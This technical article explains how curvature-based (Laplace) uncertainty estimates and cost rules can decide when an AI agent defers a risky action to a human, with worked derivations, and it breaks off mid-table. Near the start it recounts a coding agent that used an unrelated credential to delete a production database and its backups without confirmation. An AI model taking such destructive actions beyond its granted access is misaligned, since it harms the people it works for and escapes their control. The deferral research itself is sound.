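# Using curvature-based epistemic uncertainty to decide when AI agents should defer to humans

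## Background: what a model does not know, and how the shape of its loss shows it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run commands, send messages and change files. Some of these actions are irreversible. Before an irreversible action, the software around the agent can either let it proceed or ask a person to decide. One possible basis for that choice is curvature-based uncertainty, which uses the shape of a trained network's loss to estimate how much the model's answer depends on things its training data did not determine. If the estimate is high, the software leaves the decision to the person.

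In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, reported the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for tests. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it found an unrelated connection to the cloud provider Railway that had permission to delete data, and used it to remove a storage volume holding the live data and the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm any step. Railway later recovered the recent data.

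When the founder demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". That is poor evidence of the model's state at the time, because a language model composes such explanations afterwards, and there is no record of anyone measuring its uncertainty when it issued the command. A confirmation prompt at Railway would probably have prevented the loss without any mathematics. But as *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out, an agent that refers everything to a person saves that person no work. An uncertainty score is useful if it can pick out the few commands that a person should check.

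### Two reasons to be unsure

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should, gives the example of the instruction "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. More training would not reveal which of these a particular user meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Railway documented whether deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and a model that had seen enough examples of this behaviour would have got it right.

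In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose asking the user when something is ambiguous, and searching for a missing fact or handing over to someone who knows it. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear once an agent has tools. For example, an unreliable data service looks like noise to the agent, but the agent can reduce that noise by repeating the query.

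A single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An agent choosing between two commands might give each a probability of 50%. Suppose ten versions of its underlying model, with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), fit the training data equally well. If all ten give each command 50%, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five give 100% to one command and five give 100% to the other, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because more data would show which five were right.

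Researchers usually split the total uncertainty using entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual versions plus the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Mutual information is high when plausible weights disagree. The total is one bit in both examples above, but it is all average entropy when the ten versions each give 50%, and all mutual information when five are certain of one answer and five are certain of the other. In active learning, where a model selects the examples that people should label next, researchers call the mutual information the BALD score.

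A deployed language model has a single set of weights. Treating those weights as the only plausible ones makes the mutual information zero by construction, as Lin and colleagues explain, so all of the model's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, including the part that comes from lack of knowledge. The distinction may still be recoverable from the model's hidden states. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers used these states to tell questions that have no answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

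### Steep and flat directions

The ten versions stand in for a posterior, the probability distribution over a model's weights given its training data and a prior. The prior describes which weights are plausible before any data are seen, and in practice it usually favours small ones. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training examples, typically with an added penalty on large weights. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, observe that this penalised loss already defines a posterior, in which weight settings with lower loss are more probable. Ordinary training finds the most probable setting and discards all other information about how the loss varies with the weights.

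Curvature recovers some of the information that training discards. It measures how fast the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In a steep direction, even a small change worsens the fit to the training examples, so the data constrain the weights tightly. In a flat direction, the weights can change a lot without affecting the model's outputs on those examples, so the data do not favour one position over another.

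A model with two weights illustrates the consequence. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Suppose that in every training example the two inputs are equal and the correct output is twice their common value. The data then determine only that the weights sum to 2, so weights of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, as do 2 and 0. From any of these fits, raising both weights together increases the loss, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

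All three settings predict 6 for the new input (3, 3), but they predict 3, 6 and 0 for (3, 0). The penalty on large weights will have pulled the trained model's weights towards 1 and 1, so it returns a single prediction of about 3 for (3, 0), with nothing to indicate that this is a guess.

The same reasoning applies to a language model, which has billions of weights instead of two, so a direction is a joint change to many of them. The Laplace approximation replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where the loss is flat. A prediction is uncertain when moving the weights along the wide directions changes the output. This tends to happen with unfamiliar inputs, because the training data lacked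 the examples that would have constrained the weights in those directions.

Grünefeld and colleagues draw on several studies that found the loss of a large network curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. Along the flat directions the data barely constrain the weights, so the prior alone determines the width of the Gaussian and therefore the size of the estimated uncertainty. The Gaussian also covers only the area around one trained solution, so it leaves out very different sets of weights that fit the data just as well.

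### From digit recognition to language models

The Laplace approximation dates from the eighteenth century. Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, applied the idea at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where they had a network that recognised digits. They worked out the range of weights consistent with the training data, then how sensitive the output was to movement within that range, which gave them an error bar for each output. They noted that even noise-free data can leave the output uncertain, through "lack of data quantity, not quality". MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, extended the approach into a full Bayesian treatment, including a way to compare models and set the prior from the training data alone. The approach was hard to apply to larger networks, because the full curvature of a network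 with a million weights is a table of a million by a million numbers. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, replaced that table with two small matrices for each layer, known as Kronecker factors. Their version needed no retraining, and on unfamiliar inputs it gave better uncertainty estimates than a simpler version that kept only the table's diagonal.

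Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, released laplace, a software library that adds the approximation to an already trained network, even a downloaded one. In their experiments, the method was competitive with more popular alternatives and needed less computation, contrary to its reputation as demanding, awkward and inferior. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied it to LlaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They limited the calculation to the roughly 6 million weights in the LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices trained on top of the frozen model during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on small datasets had made the model overconfident, and the approximation considerably improved the match between its probabilities and its accuracy on six common-sense reasoning tasks. Those tasks were multiple-choice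 or true/false questions, which are quite different from an agent composing a shell command. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σTransfer*, aim to reduce the computation the method needs by choosing the strength of the prior on a small network and reusing it on a much larger one.

### Abstention, deferral, escalation and gates

Abstention means declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over. Deferral means passing the decision to another decision-maker. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) presents deferral as a generalisation of abstention, in which a case the model declines goes to an outside expert. Escalation is deferral up a hierarchy, to a human in *Act or Escalate?* and to a stronger model in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*.

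*AgentAbstain* counts an agent as abstaining if it refuses, asks for confirmation before an irreversible, high-stakes action, or finishes the safe parts of a job while declining the dangerous part. An agent gets no credit if it does no damage only because something in its environment blocked the command.

A gate is a rule that lets a model act when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and stops it otherwise. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes an action and the system computes an uncertainty score for it. If the score is high, a larger model reasons about the step from scratch. A person could take the larger model's place without any change to the gate.

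### How to tell whether a score is any good

AUROC is the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a random wrong case above a random right one. Suppose an agent proposes five actions with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the actions scored 0.4 and 0.9 are wrong. Pairing each wrong action with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong action has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC can also measure how well a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, which is a different task from detecting errors.

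A gate on these scores trades the share of cases the agent handles, called coverage, against accuracy on those cases:

| Gate | Share of actions allowed | Accuracy on those actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop above 0.3 | 40% | 100% |
| Stop above 0.6 | 80% | 75% |
| No gate | 100% | 60% |

Plotting the error rate at every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. Lin and colleagues note that, for agents, this curve omits the drawbacks of stopping halfway through a task, such as half-finished work.

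Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, that bin has a gap of 20 points. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and a different choice can sometimes change which method scores best.

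A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless as a gate. An agent that reported 60% confidence for each of the five actions above would be perfectly calibrated, since three of the five are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A score can also rank errors well even if its probabilities are badly off, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Negative log-likelihood is sensitive to both faults. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over cases, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes such mistakes less heavily.

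### Who can run these methods

All of these curvature methods need the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how the loss or the output responds to a small change in each weight. A backward pass through the network computes the gradients. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet receives only text, sometimes with token probabilities, and so cannot apply these methods. PocketOS had only this kind of access to Claude, while Anthropic had the weights.

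Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, measuring the curvature also requires data. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the original training data are usually unavailable, even for models that are considered open. A company that fine-tunes its own adapter is better placed because it has the weights, the gradients and the fine-tuning examples, as Yang and colleagues did. The resulting estimate includes the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after training on those examples, but leaves out any uncertainty about the frozen model underneath.

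## When handing a decision to a human pays

A company that runs an agent behind a gate pays for mistakes and for people's time. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action and c_h the cost of having a person decide one case. For a case x, let e_m(x) be the probability that the model's proposed action is wrong and e_h(x) the probability that the person would choose wrongly. Letting the agent act costs c_w × e_m(x) on average. Deferring costs c_h + c_w × e_h(x), because the company pays for the person's time in every case and still bears the person's mistakes. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

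c_w × (e_m(x) − e_h(x)) > c_h

The agent should defer when its probability of being right is below 1 − e_h(x) − c_h/c_w. This rule assumes that the person's decision replaces the agent's and that a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it.

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100, a review takes time worth 15, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. The threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 15/100 = 0.80. Referring a command has an expected loss of 20, with 15 from the reviewer's time and 5 from the reviewer's errors. Running a command that has a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of 30, so the agent should refer it. At 90%, the expected loss is 10, so the agent should run it. If a mistake caused a loss of 1,000, the threshold would rise to 0.935. It could never exceed 0.95, however bad the mistake, because review doesn't reduce errors when the model is right more often than the reviewer.

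Chow's rule, from 1970, assumes an infallible human. A classifier may reject an input at a fixed price, and it should answer only if the probability of its best answer is at least 1 minus that price. With e_h at zero, the price in the example is 15/100, so the threshold is 0.85. If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, a company using this threshold would waste money by referring commands with probabilities between 0.80 and 0.85. At 0.83, running the command costs 17 and referring it costs 20.

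Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proved in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) that a human who errs at a constant rate still fits Chow's framework, because the errors can be added to the penalty for deferring. Here that gives a penalty of 0.20 and restores the threshold of 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same penalty to argue that the probability estimate has to be accurate only near the threshold, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Real people do not err at a constant rate, which is a harder problem.

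### Language models do not follow the rule unaided

An agent could in principle apply the rule itself, by estimating its chance of being right and comparing the expected losses from acting and escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in *Act or Escalate?* with eight models from four families. The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, which Wikipedia comments people had labelled toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A set of moral dilemmas served as a side check. After each prediction, the model chose to implement it or escalate to a human. The only loss from escalating was the human's labour, so the correct policy was Chow's rule.

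Most prompts included a clue with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The researchers varied that figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate most cases even at perfect accuracy. These prompts gave no costs, so no single threshold was correct. But a company that switched models would have changed its escalation policy without knowing it. None of the eight is a leading model today, and the spread matters more than the individual figures.

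The researchers then removed the clue and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one loan condition to 27 points too high on one toxicity condition. A constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. In the running example, a model that overstates its chances by 10 points would run commands with only a 70% chance of being right.

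Stating the costs helped some models. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, escalating had the lower expected cost if the model's chance of being right was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62.0% of cases by default, 63.9% when told the costs, and 61.9% with extended thinking alone. Combining the two raised this to 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations raised it to almost 100%, even on a dataset it had not trained on.

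That near-perfect score depended on the clue. Without the clue, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. So the cost calculation is easy to teach, but a sound value for e_m is hard to get.

### When epistemic uncertainty is the right trigger

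The cost rule requires a probability of error and an estimate of the human's advantage. A BALD score measures epistemic uncertainty in bits and provides neither, so a high score does not by itself justify deferring, even though a person may know what the model has not learned. The table applies the costs above to four invented commands, each with a 50% chance of being wrong.

| What the right command depends on | Epistemic uncertainty | Human error | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring |
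|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented behaviour that the engineer knows and the model has not learned | High | 0.05 | 50 | 20 |
| Behaviour of a new service that neither has seen | High | 0.50 | 50 | 65 |
| Pure chance, such as which of two identical disks will fail first | Low | 0.50 | 50 | 65 |
| A fact that the engineer knows and the prompt leaves out | Low | 0.05 | 50 | 20 |

A gate on epistemic uncertainty would refer the documented behaviour and the new service. The cost rule refers the documented behaviour and the missing fact. The two agree on pure chance, where a gate on total uncertainty would waste the engineer's time, and this is the real advantage of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They disagree on the other two commands. (For the new service, running the command is merely the cheaper of two bad options, and the agent should look for a third.)

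The missing fact is the more awkward case for curvature methods. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, compare the human with an ideal predictor, one that has learned everything the visible input can reveal about the answer. A human can beat that predictor only by having information outside the input. Call its error e*. The human's advantage is then

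e_m − e_h = (e_m − e*) + (e* − e_h)

Epistemic uncertainty is informative about e_m − e*, the error that more training could remove. The difference e* − e_h is positive only if the person has information that the model was never given. Deferring to a well-informed person could therefore still be worthwhile for an ideal predictor, which has no epistemic uncertainty left, but no calculation on the weights would reveal this.

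The gate usually lacks the person's extra information too. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a group of cases that the gate cannot tell apart. The engineer knows the background in half of them and is right 95% of the time there, but only 55% of the time in the rest. The engineer averages 75%, so the gate would never defer, even if reviews were free, and the error rate would stay at 20%. Sending the engineer only the cases with a known background would cut it to 12.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a gate without the deciding information generally cannot close such a gap, however well it is calibrated.

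A good uncertainty score can also be useless if the other decision-maker is too weak. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model answered 600 questions about which command to give, passing its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. The reasoning model alone was right 69% of the time, while a fast model trained on the task scored 86%. Deferring by confidence beat deferring at random, but no rate of deferral raised the pair's score above 86%. The second decision-maker was a model, but the same would be true of a human reviewer who was too tired or inexperienced to be more accurate than the fast model on the cases it deferred.

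For a curvature-based gate, this suggests taking e_m from the prediction averaged over plausible weights, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The epistemic part can then help estimate whether a person would do better. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses the theory of deferral to reach a similar principle, that a model should defer when the answer is ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert".

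### Training the rule on human performance

Learning to defer estimates the human's advantage from records of human decisions. Madras and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a melanoma detection model that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. An ordinary rejection rule would pass those cases to the doctor because the model is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. The model should also hand over cases it is fairly sure about when the doctor is especially good at them.

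In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a network to decide when to defer by adding one output, for deferral, to its possible labels. On every training example, the loss rewards probability placed on the correct label and, if the recorded human answer was also correct, on deferral. With enough data and a flexible enough network, deferral gets the highest score exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. For example, if the best label has a probability of 0.7 and the human is right with probability 0.9, the two outputs settle at 0.7/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 0.37 and 0.47, and the system defers. This version doesn't account for the human's time, but a term for it can be added to the loss.

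A simpler approach is to train the model as usual, estimate the human's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model has limited capacity. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. When the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and doesn't separate the classes in either. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. A curvature gate added to a finished model loses this benefit, because training has already divided the model's capacity without accounting for the human who will handle the deferred cases.

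The method's main requirement is a set of human decisions on the same cases the model sees, and few companies have a record of what their engineers would have done at each step of an agent's work. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people's errors follow common patterns. Nalisnick and colleagues identify another limit, which is that the better the human is, the more precisely the rule has to track where the human is right. Eventually the rule contains so much of the human's knowledge that the human may no longer be needed.

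A deferral rule trained on past cases may also work poorly on new kinds of cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty methods handle out-of-distribution inputs better because they don't use domain-specific patterns to learn when to defer. If that is right, an agent could use a learned rule for familiar work and an uncertainty score to catch inputs unlike those the rule was trained on.

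Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language-model agents in *Calibration Is Not Control*. Two situations can carry the same risk of failure even though intervening would prevent failure in only one, and recalibrating the risk scores without changing their order cannot separate them. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the researchers trained the same type of estimator on the same inputs to predict the benefit of intervening instead of failure. Regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, which fits their account that the method can help only where the benefit of intervening varies.

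### How well people do on the cases they receive

A gate sends people the cases that are hard for the model, and these are often hard for people too. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented by Konuk, Welch and colleagues at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2024, measured this for ovarian tumours. It used 17,119 ultrasound images from 3,652 patients in eight countries, with diagnoses confirmed by tissue analysis. Sixty-six doctors took part, and about 14 assessed each examination. The doctors' error rate rose as the model's certainty fell, but more slowly than the model's error rate, so the doctors did better than the model when its certainty was below a threshold.

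Joint performance therefore peaked at an intermediate referral rate. Referring the least certain cases produced better results than either the model or the doctors alone. Beyond what the researchers call a "sweet spot", each further referral moved a case from a model that was probably right to a doctor who was somewhat less likely to be right. The usual risk–coverage curve does not show this decline because it counts only the cases the model keeps, so a model that refers everything looks perfect.

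The best referral rate varied widely. On images from familiar hospitals and equipment, a model with temperature scaling, a simple correction to its stated probabilities, did best when it kept 95% of cases and referred the rest. A model trained by Stein variational gradient descent, which produces a varied set of networks, did best when it kept 60%. On images from unfamiliar scanners, the joint systems raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed tumours and false alarms, by about 4% over either the model or the doctors alone, while using 75% less of the doctors' time. The team compared seven ways of building the model and found none clearly superior. For each, they reported only the certainty measure and threshold with the best joint result, so a hospital that had to choose these in advance should expect smaller gains.

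Neither that comparison nor the fact-checking experiments in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) counted the cost of human time. In the experiments, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. They also saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. When GPT-4o put a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy was to automate those confident cases and send people the rest.

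A second experiment confirmed the prediction:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Selective automation did best, but it beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points. Charging for people's time could erase that gain. At the costs used earlier, it would not be worth referring a statement even if GPT-4o were completely undecided about it. Human review would lower the chance of error from 0.50 to 0.38, and that reduction of 0.12 is worth 12, but the review costs 15.

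Human error also depends on how the gate presents a case. The participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. They were also overconfident, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. An engineer who receives a long stream of commands, nearly all of them harmless, may develop similar habits. If so, a company that measures e_h during careful, unhurried work will set its threshold too high and refer too many commands to humans.

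Interrupting an agent can make it perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examined agents that a critic model interrupted mid-task. The interruptions lowered the success rate of agents that already succeeded often, in some cases drastically. Agents that usually failed gained only 1 to 3 percentage points, even with an idealised critic. A human reviewer may do better than a model critic, but these results are a reason to run a small trial before adding human review to an agent that mostly works.

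### Retrieve, ask or hand over

Besides acting at once or calling in an engineer, the agent can often look up the missing information at a lower cost than calling the engineer. Suppose that reading a cloud provider's documentation costs 1 and cuts the chance of a wrong command from 50% to 10%. The total cost is 1 + 10 = 11, compared with 20 for the engineer and 50 for acting at once. Retrieval suits facts that a document, a database or a harmless test can supply. These include much of what a model has not learned, so high epistemic uncertainty is often a reason to look something up before asking a human.

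*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, by whether the missing information concerned the user or the outside world. It concerned the outside world, such as the state of a booking or an airline's rules, in 89.1% of steps, and the user in 10.9%. The paper's system generates several readings of the user's request and predicts the next action under each. If the readings lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the action is still uncertain once the reading is fixed, it checks with read-only tools, and otherwise it acts.

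The system completed 28.17% of the tasks, 4.57 points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. The success rate is still low, and it comes from a small model with 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues call the disagreement between readings aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. A BALD score does the reverse, since it measures disagreement between different settings of the weights and counts that as epistemic. A curvature score therefore cannot simply replace either of Li and colleagues' quantities.

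Asking the user makes sense when the request itself lacks information that a manual or an expert reviewer couldn't supply, such as which emails the user wants to keep. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report its confidence in the action separately from its doubt about the request, and only doubt about the request triggers a question. On a version of ALFWorld in which half the tasks lacked necessary details, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over an agent that reported a single confidence figure. The method uses only prompting and needs no access to the model's weights.

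Handing a decision to a human makes sense in the remaining cases, where the agent has checked what it can, the request is clear, and a person has expertise or background that the agent cannot retrieve. If the outcome is a matter of chance, none of these responses reduces the error, but the agent may be able to limit the harm from a mistake. For example, taking a fresh backup before a deletion might reduce the loss caused by a wrong command from 100 to 20. With the same reviewer, the threshold for acting alone would then fall from 0.80 to 0.20.

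## From curvature to an uncertain prediction

The cost rule needs a probability of error for each proposed action. A curvature method supplies one by averaging the model's predictions over the Gaussian around its trained weights.

### The derivation

Let θ be the list of weights and θ* their trained values. The penalised loss L(θ) is the negative log-probability of the training labels, summed over all examples, plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. A larger λ, called the prior precision, keeps the weights closer to zero. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)).

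Turning exp(−L(θ)) into a proper probability distribution would require an integral over every weight at once, which is intractable for a deep network. The Laplace approximation avoids the integral by replacing L near θ* with its second-order Taylor expansion:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ (H + λI) (θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient of L at θ*, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss without its penalty, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term λI is the penalty's own curvature, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term disappears. What remains is a quadratic bowl, and the exponential of minus a quadratic bowl is a Gaussian:

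θ ~ N(θ*, (H + λI)⁻¹)

For a single weight with curvature h, the variance is 1/(h + λ).

H is a sum over the training examples, but most training code averages the loss. With N examples, a prior precision of λ therefore corresponds to a weight-decay setting of λ/N (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020, *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*). An engineer with 10,000 examples who adds λ to the averaged curvature underweights the data relative to the prior by a factor of 10,000.

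The next step carries the uncertainty from the weights to the output. Let f(x, θ) be the logit for input x, the score that the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts into a probability. A network is not linear in its weights, so the method replaces it with a first-order expansion:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

J(x), the Jacobian, is the row of derivatives of the logit with respect to each weight. A linear function of a Gaussian is itself Gaussian, so the logit has mean f(x, θ*) and variance

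v(x) = J(x) (H + λI)⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ

The variance is large when the logit is sensitive to weights that the data barely constrain. Changing λ changes the variance but not the mean, as Bergna and colleagues point out. With more than two possible answers, J has one row per logit and v becomes a covariance matrix.

### Two commands worked by hand

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to judge whether a command is safe, using an adapter with two weights. The adapter adds w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the frozen model's logit. The feature x₁ is 1 for commands to a familiar service, and x₂ is 1 for commands to a service that hardly appears in the fine-tuning data. J(x) is then (x₁, x₂).

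Let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 40 and 0.1, and let λ = 1. Two commands, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a logit of 2.0, so the model gives each a probability of 0.88 of being safe. A fine-tuning example with that probability adds 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, to the curvature. The entries 40 and 0.1 therefore correspond to about 380 examples of the familiar service and one of the unfamiliar one.

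The logit variances are 1/(40 + 1) = 0.024 for the familiar service and 1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.91 for the unfamiliar one. Moving the logit by one standard deviation either way gives probabilities from 0.86 to 0.90 for the first command and from 0.74 to 0.95 for the second.

The cost rule needs the average of the sigmoid over these logits, which has no exact formula. The probit approximation comes close by dividing the logit by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the sigmoid:

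| Input | Logit variance | Shrunken logit | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar service | 0.024 | 2.0/1.005 = 1.99 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar service | 0.91 | 2.0/1.165 = 1.72 | 0.85 |

The correction lowers the second probability because the sigmoid flattens as it nears 1. Lowering the logit by one standard deviation reduces the probability by 14 points, while raising it by the same amount adds only 7. The correction divides the logit by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so with two possible answers the model's preferred answer stays the same.

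This is a small change for such different amounts of evidence. At the 0.80 threshold from the earlier example, the agent would run both commands.

### The BALD score

The BALD score shows the difference more clearly. A program computes it by drawing logits from the Gaussian, converting each to a probability, and subtracting the average entropy of those probabilities from the entropy of their average. The table uses only five logits so that the calculation can be followed by hand. They lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations from 2.0, so their mean and variance match the Gaussian's exactly.

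| | Familiar service | Unfamiliar service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled probabilities | 0.854, 0.872, 0.881, 0.889, 0.903 | 0.639, 0.821, 0.881, 0.922, 0.969 |
| Average probability | 0.880 | 0.846 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.530 bits | 0.619 bits |
| Average entropy | 0.528 bits | 0.549 bits |
| BALD score | 0.002 bits | 0.070 bits |

With a very large number of random draws, the scores settle at 0.0019 and 0.071 bits, a ratio of about 38.

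Two commands can have the same corrected probability but different BALD scores. A third command with a logit of 1.72 and no variance would also have a probability of 0.85, and the expected loss from running it would be the same as for the unfamiliar service. But its BALD score would be zero, and more training examples would not make the prediction more certain.

When the variance is small, we can estimate the mutual information without sampling. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) proves that with enough data, the mutual information approaches the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). In terms of the logit variance v, this is p(1 − p)v/2. For the unfamiliar service, the formula gives 0.069 bits, close to the sampled value.

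The factor p(1 − p) also makes the BALD score small when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, even if the logit variance is high. If the unfamiliar command had a logit of 6 instead of 2, its logit variance would still be 0.91, but its BALD score would be only about 0.003 bits, little more than the familiar command's. A gate on BALD alone can therefore pass an input whose prediction is very confident but poorly supported by the training data. Logging the logit variance alongside the score would reveal such cases.

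### Four matrices that go by the name of curvature

The derivation calls for the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives, but most implementations use something else. For a single logit, the chain rule splits each example's contribution to the Hessian into two terms:

Jᵀ Λ J + r ∇²f

Λ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, and the residual r is the first derivative. For a yes-or-no answer, Λ is p(1 − p) and r is p minus the label. ∇²f contains the network's second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large network and can make the Hessian negative in some directions. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN) keeps only the first term of the Hessian, which is never negative for the usual losses.

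*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) compares the two matrices on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimisers. With its constant set to 10, the function is (1 − x₁)² + 10(x₂ − x₁²)². At the point (0, 1), the formulas give a Hessian of diag(−38, 20) and a GGN of diag(2, 20). With λ = 1, the Hessian would imply a variance of −1/37 in the first direction, which is meaningless because a variance cannot be negative, while the GGN gives 1/3. At the function's minimum, (1, 1), both residuals are zero, so the two matrices are equal.

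The Fisher information uses only gradients. For each input, it takes the gradient of the log-probability of a label, multiplies that gradient by its transpose to form a matrix, and averages the matrix over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives the conditions under which the Fisher equals the GGN. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifiers and language models meet them.

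The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the training data instead.

| Matrix | What it uses | Can it be negative? | When it matches another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Every second derivative of the loss | Yes | It is the exact curvature |
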